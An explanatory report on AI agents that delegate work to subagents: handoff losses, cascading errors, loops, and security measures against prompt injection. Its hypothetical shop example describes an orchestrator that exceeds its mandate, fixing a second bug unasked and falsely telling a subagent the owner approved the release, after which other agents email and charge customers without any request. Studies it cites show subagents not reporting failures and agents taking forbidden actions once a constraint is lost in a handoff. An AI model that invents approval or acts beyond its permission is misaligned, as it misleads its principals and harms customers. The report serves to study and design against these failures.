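# AI agents that set tasks for other agents: coordination failures, security and oversight

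## How does one AI agent come to write instructions for another?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a program or sending a message, and reads the result, until it gives a final answer. Many agents now split large tasks into parts and pass them to other agents, which usually run on the same model or a cheaper one. The first agent writes the instructions in ordinary language and the second carries them out, often without a person reading them first. Two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, work this way.

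A model's context is all the text it is given as input when it generates its next output. This text is the model's only information about its task, apart from what it learned in training. The context usually starts with a system prompt, which holds standing instructions from whoever built the product, followed by the user's messages and the model's own earlier output. To act, the model writes a tool call, which is a short structured request to do something such as open a file or run a command. Software outside the model carries out the request and adds the result to the context.

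An agent starts another agent through an ordinary tool call, whose main input is a piece of text. The agent that divides the task and assigns the parts is the orchestrator. An agent that works on an assigned part is a subagent, and the instructions it gets from the orchestrator are a delegated prompt. The software developer Simon Willison describes a subagent as a fresh copy of the agent, with a new context that begins with a fresh prompt. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, a user can choose which subagent runs by naming it, but the model still writes the prompt.

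### One delegation, step by step

Suppose the owner of an online shop tells a coding agent that customers who reload the checkout page get their discount twice, and asks it to fix the bug and publish the fix.

The agent reads the code and finds a function that applies the discount on every page load. It makes a plan: correct the function, test it, publish. It makes the correction itself. The tests will print thousands of lines that no later step needs, so it acts as an orchestrator for that part and starts a subagent with this prompt:

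> A function in checkout/discounts.py applied the discount again on every page reload. I changed it to apply once per order. Run everything in tests/checkout. Then add a test that reloads the page three times with a discount code and checks the total. Don't change files outside tests/ and don't publish anything. Tell me how many tests passed, the error message for any that failed, and whether you saw the same bug anywhere else.

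The subagent starts with a separate context. It has neither the owner's message nor the files that the orchestrator read. A new subagent in Claude Code gets its own system prompt, the delegated prompt, the project's standing instruction files and a snapshot of the state of the code, and not much more. Two of the built-in subagents skip the instruction files as well. For those, Anthropic advises users to have the orchestrator restate any rule that matters, such as a folder to ignore. (Claude Code can also start a "fork", a subagent that inherits the whole conversation.)

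The subagent now runs its own loop. It runs the tests, reads the output, writes the new test, and notices that gift cards have the same fault in a second file. It then reports in a few sentences that all the tests pass, but a gift card still counts twice after a reload. Only this report enters the orchestrator's context, while the test output stays in the subagent's.

The orchestrator must now make a decision that its plan didn't cover. It could publish the discount fix alone or ask the owner about the gift cards. Suppose it instead corrects the second file too, has the subagent test again, gets a clean report, and starts another subagent to publish the new version. The new subagent's prompt includes the sentence "The owner has approved this release."

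Real systems follow the same loop at a larger scale. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the one the company was running in mid-2025. A lead agent studies the user's question, saves a plan, and starts subagents that search the web separately. It reads their findings and decides whether to start more. When it has enough information, a final agent matches the report's claims to their sources. The developers learned that a delegated prompt needs an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task. Their first prompts were as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", which led one subagent to investigate the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

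### Calls, files and message boards

The shop example uses the most direct route, in which one agent calls another and waits for the answer. Calls can nest, so a subagent in Claude Code can start subagents of its own. By default, these can go up to three layers below the main conversation, and up to 20 can run at once, with no limit on the total over a session.

An agent can also leave instructions in a file or a memory for a later agent to read, and the writer may have stopped running by then. Anthropic's lead research agent saved its plan this way because the software cut off any context longer than 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the plan could otherwise have been lost. InfoQ (2026) reports that in Codex, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra similarly keeps notes from one stretch of context to the next and can search the earlier stretches. Claude Code can give a subagent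 a memory folder that lasts across conversations. When the subagent next starts, the software copies the opening of the main memory file, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, into its system prompt, so notes written by an agent appear where a developer's standing instructions normally go.

The third route is a message board, or anything else that a group of peers can all read and write. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature in which a lead agent puts tasks on a shared list, and a teammate that finishes one task takes the next free one without waiting for an order. Teammates also write to each other by name. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents worked without a lead. They all got the same prompt, to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and a forum on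 which to coordinate. On the same core code, they found about as many flaws per token as agents working independently. A post on such a board may be a request, a finding or a passing remark, and any agent that reads it may act on it. Anthropic found that current agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with a defined input and output. They do worse with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear rank.

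### Who draws up the plan

In a fixed workflow, a person decides beforehand which agents run and what they receive. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes an example in Codex, where the user supplies a spreadsheet and one instruction template, and Codex starts a subagent for each row, filling the template's blanks from that row. Anyone who reads the template and the spreadsheet knows almost word for word what each subagent will be told.

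When the orchestrator plans the workflow as it goes, no one can know the prompts in advance, because each one depends on what came back from the last. The number of agents isn't fixed either. Early versions of Anthropic's research system started 50 subagents for simple questions. Anthropic responded by adding rules of thumb to the lead agent's prompt: one agent and three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research.

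Claude Code now has something in between, which Anthropic calls a dynamic workflow. The model writes a program that starts the subagents, and Anthropic says one session can run tens to hundreds of them. Anthropic describes the difference from ordinary delegation as "who holds the plan". In a dynamic workflow, the plan is in the program, so a user can read the whole plan before it runs and save it to run again. But a model still writes the plan, and reading the program doesn't reveal every instruction, because the program can put one agent's output into the next agent's prompt.

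The decision to delegate has also been moving from people to models. In the spring of 2026, according to OpenAI, Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked. By September, OpenAI offered a setting called Ultra that lets ChatGPT delegate on its own initiative if parallel work would make the result much faster or better. At most other settings, the user still has to ask. Claude Code normally delegates without waiting for a request, and it may also form a team of agents unasked if the user has switched on agent teams.

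### What developers gain and what they pay

The most obvious reason to delegate is speed. Subagents can work at the same time. In Anthropic's research system, searching in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

Developers also want to keep the orchestrator's context clean. According to OpenAI, useful information in a long context gets buried under logs and notes ("context pollution"), and the model performs worse as less relevant detail piles up ("context rot"). A subagent keeps this material in its own context and sends back a summary.

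Another benefit is that a developer can specialize subagents, for example by giving one permission only to read files and running another on a cheaper model for routine work.

The main drawback of using several agents is the extra computation. In Anthropic's data from 2025, a single agent used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a system of several agents used about fifteen times as many. On Anthropic's internal research test, a lead agent with subagents scored 90.2% higher than the lead agent's model working alone, but it is unclear how much of this gain came from dividing the work. On a public test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in results. Anthropic thinks these systems succeed mainly because they use enough tokens, so a single agent with the same token budget might close part of the gap.

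A more controlled comparison was less favorable to delegation. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked four models to look up small batches of facts, such as the publication years of five books. Either a single agent did all the searching, or an orchestrator with no search tool had to hand every item to subagents running on the same model. Across 32 combinations of model, subject and period, the delegating system was less accurate than the single agent in 21 cases, more accurate in 10 and equal in one. For facts older than the models' training data, both averaged 77% accuracy. For newer facts, the single agent averaged 75% and the delegating system 66%.

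The models in that study date from 2025, and stronger ones may delegate better. The tasks were also small, and five lookups probably don't strain one agent's context much. The study therefore tests delegation where it is least useful, while Anthropic's test favored broad questions with many independent parts. Both results can be right, because delegation seems to help when the work is too broad for one agent's context, but on a short job it mainly adds a handoff where something can go wrong.

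### Text and authority

The last subagent in the shop example has the sentence "The owner has approved this release" in its context. The owner asked for the discount fix but never heard about the gift cards, so the orchestrator claimed more permission than it had. In a worse case, the orchestrator could have copied the sentence from a comment that a stranger left in a file, and the subagent would have read the same words.

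An order from the user, a report from a subagent and a web page all reach the receiving model as text in its context, and nothing in that text proves who wrote it or with what authority. This is the central difficulty with instructions between agents, and attackers exploit it through prompt injection, in which they plant text that an agent will read and mistake for an instruction.

Developers try to supply the missing information from outside. OpenAI's published rules for its models include a "Chain of Command", which OpenAI describes as a framework for deciding which instructions apply. Claude Code tracks which agent sent each message and labels the text accordingly. A subagent treats messages from the agent that started it as normal direction of its task. When the subagent reports back, its report arrives under a header with a warning that any instructions or claims of approval inside it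 carry no authority from the user. Anthropic applies a similar label to messages between a user's separate sessions, which the model can send without being asked.

But a label is also text, so the model still has to read it correctly and give it weight, and someone could forge it. Claude Code therefore scans each report for passages that imitate its markings and inserts a backslash so that they read as ordinary text. Anthropic notes that the scan doesn't judge whether the content is malicious.

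Permission checks are more reliable because they run in the software, outside the model's context. When Claude Code stops to ask the user for approval, no agent's message can count as the answer. In the shop, the software would ask the owner about publishing only if publishing were one of the actions that require approval.

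## What gets lost when a task is handed from one agent to another?

In the shop example, the subagent that tested the discount fix never read the owner's message, and the orchestrator never saw the thousands of lines the tests printed. Each had only the text the other wrote for it. Stojanovska and colleagues call this an information boundary. It keeps each context short, but if the orchestrator's delegated prompt or the subagent's report leaves something out, the other agent has to work or plan without it, and often neither can tell that anything is missing.

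### Instructions on the way down

To write a good delegated prompt, an orchestrator has to work out what the receiving agent doesn't know. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren et al., 2026) tests this skill on its own. In each of 110 scenarios, a model gets a list of subagent roles, such as a coder and a reviewer, and 7 to 13 pieces of information in random order. To pass, it must give every role all the pieces that role needs and no others. In one version it lists the pieces' numbers, and in another it writes the prompts. Across 33 commercial models, the average pass rate was 17.2%. GPT-5.5 was far ahead at 62.0%, while Anthropic's best model in the test, Claude Fable 5, passed 31.4%.

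Models often left out background that several roles needed, with omission rates of 12% to 45% depending on the role and the arrangement of agents. They also gave roles too much information. If the reviewer's private tests end up in the coder's prompt, for example, the coder can write a program that passes them without solving the problem. However, the scoring is strict and Sun and colleagues didn't run the subagents, so it is unclear how many of the flawed prompts would have spoiled the work.

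In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had models build AI agents for business tasks such as checking invoices. In their own test system, an orchestrator passed the programming to a coding subagent that saw only its written instructions. The exact names of the input and output fields were lost in the handoff in about 10% of the builds. A program that returns its answer under the wrong name can be useless even if the rest of it is correct.

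Orchestrators also add false details. In the fact-finding experiment by Stojanovska and colleagues, one question was about the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5, as orchestrator, told its subagent to find the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name. The subagent answered 2015, which was correct for the song but not for the novel the user had asked about.

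When GPT-5 had to delegate, it specified the type of work (a novel, a film, a song) in up to 98% of its prompts about older books, and these guesses were right 93% of the time. For books newer than its training data, they were right only 6% of the time. Banning such guesses would also remove useful ones, such as an author's name that helped a subagent find the right book in another case. A single agent makes wrong guesses too, but it is more likely to notice the mistake because it has the user's question, its own guess and the search results in the same context.

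### Reports on the way back

Information can also be lost in the other direction, when a subagent reports back. In the same experiment, the orchestrator received each subagent's final answer but nothing about how the subagent had found it. Stojanovska and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The questions covered books, the ages of Nobel laureates, economic growth rates and the launch years of products.

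The biggest loss came when GPT-5 looked up growth rates for 2025. It got 89% right working alone, but 35% when it had to delegate every lookup. In one trace on growth rates, the orchestrator told a subagent to take the figure from the World Bank's website, which blocks automated readers. The subagent couldn't open the page but didn't say so in its report, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that ran into the same block.

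Across all the models and questions, single agents still answered about 73% of items correctly after a website refused them a page, compared with 54% under forced delegation. A single agent receives the error message and can look elsewhere, whereas an orchestrator has that information only if the subagent reports it. This difference may not explain the whole gap, because the delegating systems also ran into more refusals.

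When the orchestrator could choose whether to delegate, it answered 21% of items from memory, and accuracy on the newer facts averaged 64%, slightly lower than when it had to delegate.

Even a correct report can go unused. One subagent running on gpt-oss-120b correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The orchestrator dated it to 2022 in its reasoning and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." Orchestrators openly disagreed with a correct answer in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases. Much more often, they sent out the same task again, which happened after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% of those about newer ones.

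An orchestrator that gets an answer without sources has few other ways to check it. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a system in which a subagent's messages report the state of its work, request changes to the plan and supply evidence from its tools. Success fell when the developers removed any one of these, and it fell most when they removed the evidence.

Stojanovska and colleagues tried to fix this by instructing subagents to report every page they couldn't open. On the growth-rate questions, this raised GPT-5's accuracy under forced delegation from 35% to 44%, still about half its accuracy when working alone. For gpt-oss-120b, accuracy fell from 73% to 64%. A second instruction, not to repeat earlier searches, had almost no effect. The orchestrator could instead receive everything the subagent saw, but that would fill its context with the material that delegation is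 supposed to keep out.

### Summaries of summaries

Long projects go through many handoffs, and each one may build on the last. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured the effect of these handoffs with 56 small text games whose rules are hidden. In one game, the player sees dials, buttons and lamps and has to discover which settings the lamps indicate. An agent that knows nothing almost never wins in a single attempt, but one that starts with a 300-character statement of the rules almost always does, so everything it needs fits into a short note.

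Liu tested a single agent that played eight attempts and kept its whole history against a chain of eight agents that played one attempt each. Each agent in the chain left the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain, where between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its history was lost. After eight agents, the chain had reached the level that the single agent reached after about four attempts.

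In one variation of the chain, each new agent received the complete record of earlier attempts. This chain did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did no harm in itself. In another variation, each player again got only 300 characters, but the writer of the note could read the complete record. On the games with the largest losses, this recovered 70% to 82% of what the ordinary chain had lost. Most of the loss therefore came from basing each note on the previous one. Some rules can be found only by comparing several attempts, which an agent can't do if it has seen only one attempt and a short note.

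Better instructions did little here as well, whether Liu asked the writers to record evidence, to revise the note they had inherited, or to keep a list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Writing every summary afresh from the full record did work, but it requires the system to keep that record and some agent to have enough room in its context to read it.

Losing a prohibition in a handoff can lead an agent to do harm, whereas losing knowledge makes it less effective. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested whether binding constraints in a workflow, such as an order to stop until some condition is met, stay in force after a handoff. When the acting agent received the original state of the workflow, it never took a forbidden action. After a light summary, the constraint was no longer in force in 25% of the runs, but the agent still took no forbidden action. After a normal handoff,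 the constraint was in force in none of the runs, and the agent took a forbidden action in 54.2% of them. The handoffs differed in wording and format as well as length, so the shortening may not be the only cause.

In a further test, agents given one set of degraded handoffs took forbidden actions 81.2% of the time. The rate was still 73.4% when the researchers restored only the condition that had to be met first, but it fell to zero when they restored the label telling the agent to stop. This suggests that the label is the most important part of the wording, and it supports giving such labels a fixed place in handoffs so that they don't depend on how an agent words its summary.

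### Handoffs in a simulated company

*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) studies handoffs in a setting closer to office work. Its benchmark, EntCollabBench, simulates a company with 11 agents in six departments, including IT, human resources, customer service and engineering. Each agent can use only the tools its role allows. Each of the 300 tasks states a goal, such as resolving an incident and informing the people affected, and needs at least two departments. To finish, an agent must recognize which parts of the task belong to other agents and pass them on with the necessary details.

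The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 53%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 48% and GPT-5.4 42%. Yu and colleagues found three recurring failures of delegation in the traces:

- **The agent didn't delegate at all.** A human resources agent, for example, had a task that included an email and a meeting, but it never called the agent responsible for them.
- **The agent passed on too little.** One agent asked a colleague to write up a knowledge-base article without supplying the text. The colleague asked for it, but the first agent's process ended without an answer.
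- **The agent delegated at the wrong time or in the wrong order.** One asked the testing agent to change a file on a branch (a separate working copy of the code) that didn't exist yet. It created the branch afterwards but never repeated the request. In other cases, a developer agent created a file itself and then asked the testing agent to create it, which failed because the file was already there.

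In the last two failures, the receiving agent could not have succeeded, however capable it was. Yu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck lies between the agents, because strong models often exceed 80% accuracy in individual roles but do much worse on whole tasks. The gap alone doesn't prove this, because three agents that each succeed 80% of the time, independently of one another, would all succeed only 51% of the time even with perfect handoffs.

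The traces are better evidence, and they show a mixture of causes. In multi-stage tasks that involved changing company records rather than approving requests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 78% of the stages but only half of the complete tasks, and models often failed at the final stage. Some of those late failures were failed handoffs, while others were errors by one agent using one tool, such as giving the calendar a person's email address instead of an account name.

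### A catalogue of failures

A team led from the University of California, Berkeley, has made the most extensive attempt to count how often these problems occur, using its Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes how six experts, starting without a list of expected errors, read 150 traces from five multi-agent frameworks. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines each. The experts named the failures they saw and continued until new traces showed no new kinds of failure.

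Three annotators then labelled small batches of traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. By the final rounds, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, on a scale that corrects for chance and where 1 is perfect agreement. The final list had 14 failure modes.

The team gave OpenAI's o1 model the definitions and some worked examples so that it could label more traces than people could read. On traces that the experts had also labelled, the model matched the experts in 94% of its decisions, with a kappa of 0.77. Without the examples, kappa was only 0.58. The full collection has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, covering programming, mathematics and general office or web tasks. The table shows each failure mode's share of all labelled failures in the October 2025 version, and the category totals are sums of those shares.

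| Category | Share of failures | Most common failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%); not recognizing when to stop (12.4%); departing from the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting differently from one's own reasoning (13.2%); drifting off the task (7.4%); assuming instead of asking (6.8%) |
| Verification | 24% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%); checking partly or not at all (8.2%); ending too early (6.2%) |

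Surprisingly few of these failures are failures to pass on information. Withholding something another agent needed accounts for 0.85%, and ignoring another agent's input for 1.9%. Including cases where an agent assumed something instead of asking, the total is still under 10%. The most common failure in the middle category, where an agent acts differently from its own reasoning, can happen to an agent working alone.

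But a count of labels doesn't measure how much damage each kind of failure does. In one trace, a task failed because of a single case of withholding. The supervisor agent repeatedly failed to log in to a phone service because the agent for that service hadn't mentioned what format the username needed. When Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of two frameworks, withholding appeared only in the failures, while faulty checking was frequent in both. The labels also depend on telling apart causes that look alike in a trace. A missing fact may have been withheld, ignored or forgotten, and Cemri and colleagues warn that the automated judge may confuse such cases.

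They also tried to repair two of the systems without changing the model. ChatDev imitates a software company, with agents playing roles such as chief executive, programmer and tester. It completed 25.0% of 32 small programming tasks. Clearer role instructions, which among other things stopped subordinate agents from ending discussions early, raised this to 34.4%. A new arrangement, in which work went back for revision until the chief technology officer agent was satisfied with the reviews, raised it to 40.6%. These gains amount to only three and five more tasks than the original system completed. On a standard programming test where ChatDev already scored 89.6%, the new arrangement added about two points.

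A better prompt improved the other system, a pair of agents for solving mathematics problems, by about five points. Reorganizing the system into a solver, a coder and a verifier helped about as much with GPT-4o but made no significant difference with GPT-4.

### Weak models or poor design?

Most of the traces in MAST come from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and models of similar age or weaker. Newer models are far more capable, so the percentages describe systems that few developers would build today. Whether newer systems still fail in the same ways depends on what causes the failures.

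Cemri and colleagues argue that better models won't be enough to prevent these failures. They note that organizations of capable people can fail if they are badly organized, and that the repairs to ChatDev improved results with the same model. If they are right, a stronger model in the same system should keep making many of the same mistakes until someone redesigns it. If weak models are the cause, the mistakes should become less common with each new generation of models, even without a redesign.

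Some of these losses become rarer with stronger models. In 100 ChatDev runs with the small open model CodeLlama, agents lost the conversation history 46 times, but with the stronger Qwen2.5-Coder it happened once. Srivastava and colleagues found that missing field names were mainly a problem for weaker models, and that splitting the work between an orchestrator and a coder didn't hurt the strongest ones.

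*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 traces of newer models diagnosing computer outages. Failed runs of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 2.6 different failure modes, compared with 4.7 for Kimi K2 and 5.3 for gpt-oss-120b. Gemini never lost the conversation history, while gpt-oss-120b lost it in 24% of its traces.

The stronger model, Gemini, still often declared a problem solved without checking properly, and this error was much more common in its failed runs than in its successful ones. Sebin and colleagues recommend changing the design so that the system accepts a result only with evidence from a tool, such as an alert that has cleared. Their agents mostly worked with tools, not with one another, so the study provides more evidence about memory and checking than about handoffs.

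The evidence on handoffs doesn't fit either explanation neatly. Liu found no loss in games that a model could learn within two attempts or couldn't learn at all, and the greatest loss in games between those extremes. With a stronger model, the loss shifted to harder games but didn't disappear. Better models should therefore make today's routine handoffs reliable, but developers will probably give those models harder work, where the same loss can return. The remedy is to write each summary from the full record, which is a matter of design.

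General ability also doesn't guarantee that a model writes good delegated prompts. In the test by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra passed 42.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 35.7%, both well below the rate for their predecessor, GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 did poorly too, despite being strong at programming. A skill that developers don't train or measure may not improve along with the others.

Better models also do better alone, which can reduce the benefit of delegation. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, discuss a rule of thumb from earlier research that coordination helps when a single agent solves less than about 45% of the tasks and hurts when it solves more. The results of Stojanovska and colleagues roughly fit this rule. Qwen, the weakest of their models when working alone, did better with forced delegation in six of eight comparisons,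 while GPT-5, the strongest, had the largest losses. Yang and Shi ran about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations and concluded that a single agent should be the default in that setting unless a team does better with the same amount of computation.

However, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* that an orchestrator with a few specialized subagents, all running on small models, could outperform a much larger model working alone, even when the larger model had the same kind of tools. The orchestrator's capability mattered more than the subagents'. Letting the orchestrator reason at length brought the largest gains, while letting the subagents do so helped little or hurt. That makes sense if much of the difficulty lies in writing the subagents' prompts and judging their reports, and it supports the common practice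 of pairing a strong orchestrator with cheaper subagents.

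## How does one bad instruction become a long chain of actions?

A distorted handoff does little harm if the next agent notices the mistake, but otherwise that agent builds on it. In the shop example, the orchestrator told a subagent that the owner had approved a release, though the owner had never heard of it. Suppose the subagent publishes the new version and writes "approved release, gift card error fixed" in the project's log. Another agent, which handles customer accounts, reads the log and starts three subagents without any request from the owner: one to rewrite the help page, one to email everyone who paid with a gift card, and one to charge the customers whose cards had counted twice.

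Researchers call such a series of failures, in which one agent's error becomes the next agent's input, a cascade.

### The arithmetic of long chains

Suppose each handoff preserves the task with probability p, independently of the others. A chain of n handoffs then succeeds with probability pⁿ. If p is 0.95, a chain of 20 handoffs succeeds only 36% of the time, and a chain of 14 or more will probably fail. A chain of 20 would succeed 90% of the time only if each handoff preserved the task about 99.5% of the time.

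A checker after every handoff can make the chain much more reliable. If it repairs 80% of the errors, the chance of an unrepaired error at each handoff falls from 5% to 1%, and the chain of 20 handoffs succeeds 82% of the time. If it misses the same kinds of errors as the workers and repairs only 20%, the chance falls only to 4%, and the chain succeeds 44% of the time.

| Handoffs | No checker | Checker repairs 20% | Checker repairs 80% |
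|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 82% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 66% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 44% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 13% | 61% |

Real checkers may well fall between these two. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of the errors. One fresh review by that model and one by a different model together found 56.7%. If checkers repaired faulty handoffs at those rates, the chain of 20 would succeed about 56% of the time with the first pair of reviews and about 65% with the second.

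The mixed pair may have done better partly because the other model was a better reviewer, since the pair had no significant advantage over two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model. Song also couldn't verify the records of the same-model reviews.

Other evidence suggests that models share blind spots. In tests with questions about medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even though they weren't told its source. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' mistakes are more alike when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. An orchestrator is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears when it checks subagents running on its own model.

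### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula can be too pessimistic because real handoffs don't fail independently. Suppose every handoff works in the easy half of tasks, while each handoff in the hard half works 90% of the time. The average success rate per handoff is still 95%, but 56% of 20-handoff chains succeed, rather than the 36% given by the formula, because the failures are concentrated in the hard tasks.

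Errors can also make further errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers put mistakes into a model's record of its own earlier steps. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the model's later steps became. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not.

The formula also ignores the possibility that a later agent may correct an error. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) passed answers to factual questions along chains of up to three agents, each of which revised the answer. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.42 to 0.27 between the first agent and the last. Accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the agents seem to have lost some correct material along with the unsupported claims.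 Each agent in these chains received the original question and every earlier answer, but subagents usually don't.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports the opposite in tests of six multi-agent frameworks, where a single planted error could lead to widespread failure. Whether an error grows or fades seems to depend on how each agent responds to bad input. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured those responses separately and used them to predict how errors would spread through six kinds of workflow. Their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual results, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical model.

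### Growth by branching

An orchestrator can start several subagents at once, and each of those may do the same, so the number of agents can grow faster than in a chain, which adds one agent at a time. If each agent starts three others, an orchestrator and four levels of subagents make 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 agents. A fifth level would bring the total to 364.

The damage from an error depends on where it enters this tree. A false statement in the first agent's instructions can reach all 120 others, while a mistake by one of the 81 agents at the bottom affects only its own report, unless the agents above pass it on. If each handoff works 95% of the time, six of the 120 will fail on average, and the chance that all of them work is 0.2%. The project can still succeed, because an orchestrator that recognizes a bad report can reject it and assign the part again.

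*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) bounds the risk of failure when n agents work independently on separate parts of a task. If the system combines their results without checking them, and one bad part spoils the whole, the risk is at most n times a single agent's. A coordinator that catches some errors lowers the risk. The paper quotes measured error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents with a central coordinator. It is unclear how much such factors affect final results, since *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found no clear relation between its own measure of error amplification and performance across 260 configurations.

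That study did find that the number of turns grows faster as agents are added. Hybrid systems, which combine a coordinator with direct messages between agents, needed 6.2 times as many turns as a single agent. With a fixed computation budget, each agent had too little to reason well once there were more than three or four.

A limit on depth alone can still allow a large number of agents. Claude Code's default limit of three layers below the main conversation allows 40 agents, including the main one, if each starts three others, and 1,111 if each starts ten.

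### Which errors an agent can recover from

In *OrchestraBench*, published in August 2026, Chen, Gu and colleagues planted errors and measured how far they spread. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a chain of calculations in which each stage needs the result of an earlier one. They altered the prompts to introduce one of five failures from MAST, the catalogue of multi-agent failures. Each failure had 30 runs, and a run counted as a recovery if the final answer was exactly right.

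They then repeated the experiment but presented the same calculation as a loan approval, with roles such as risk analyst and compliance officer. They also ran the original version on a stronger model and a weaker one.

| Planted failure | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6, loan version | Opus 4.8 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Ambiguous delegation | 30% | 40% | 10% | 20% |
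| Conflicting outputs from subagents | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Polluted context | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Acting too early | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 95% confidence interval for Sonnet's result of 30% runs from 13% to 47%. Chen and colleagues report no margin of error for the results of 0% and 100%, because every run came out the same way. But an agent that never recovers in 30 runs could still have a true recovery rate as high as about 10%.

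The agent recovered from tool failures by doing the calculation by hand, which was possible because it could tell that something had gone wrong and still had the numbers it needed. Retrying can also fix a tool failure if the fault is temporary. But if an instruction doesn't make clear which operation to perform, an agent that retries can only guess again. A polluted context is worse, because the wrong number looks like any other number and a retry uses it again. In these runs, retrying didn't repair such errors and only delayed their detection.

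In a further test, Chen and colleagues gave the agent the correct result from the previous stage and let it make corrections. It recovered from 67% of the failures other than tool faults, compared with 8% without the correct result, which was about the same as with no help. So the main obstacle was missing information, which a retry doesn't supply.

Chen and colleagues also measured the "cascade radius", the number of later stages that an error corrupts. When tool failures, which never spread, are left out, the average radius rose from 0.93 in chains of three stages to 4.67 in chains of seven. They acknowledge that most of this growth follows from the design, because a stage that uses a wrong number will produce another wrong number. The results for ambiguous instructions are more informative, since the agent sometimes guessed what the instructions meant. These instructions corrupted 3.7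 stages on average in the longest chains, where the maximum was five.

The task is very artificial. A single model performed every stage, so no separate agents exchanged messages, and an arithmetic chain lacks the surrounding detail that might expose a mistake in real work. A real loan officer, for example, might notice that an applicant's income was impossibly high. The recovery rates are therefore weak evidence about deployed systems. The ranking of the failures is more credible because it mostly held in the loan version and across the three models.

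### Loops and missing stopping rules

A tree of agents stops growing when the agents at the bottom finish their work, but a loop has no built-in end. Two agents instructed to answer every message will keep replying to each other. Two agents can also keep handing a task back and forth because each treats it as the other's job. A single agent can loop too, for example by retrying an action that will never succeed.

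*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a flaw in Bisheng, an open-source project. Part of its code calls a model again each time the model requests another web search, and each request makes the conversation longer. The model normally stops requesting searches after a while, but the code sets no maximum. Popular agent frameworks offer limits on the number of turns, but developers may leave them out, set them too high to be useful, or put them somewhere that doesn't cover the loop.

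Hou and colleagues built a program to find these loops in source code and ran it on 6,549 projects. It flagged 74 cases, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects (fewer than 1%). But the program looks only for loops that are visible in the code. It would miss, for example, two agents that keep thanking each other in a system that otherwise works as designed. The confirmed cases are flaws that could cause endless loops, and many may never have done so in practice.

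An instruction such as "stop after ten rounds" is a weak safeguard if the model has to keep count itself. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), inserting extra text into a long task disrupted a model's running count far more than its work on individual steps. Ordinary software can count the rounds reliably.

### Agents with real email and chat accounts

In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied six agents that could send email, chat on Discord and run commands on their own virtual machines. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. All used OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to these tools and gives it a lasting memory. Over two weeks, 20 researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

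The setup let untrusted people write to the agents directly, which OpenClaw's security advice warns against. People prompted most of the agents' actions. The researchers were looking for examples of failure, so the study can't show how common such failures are.

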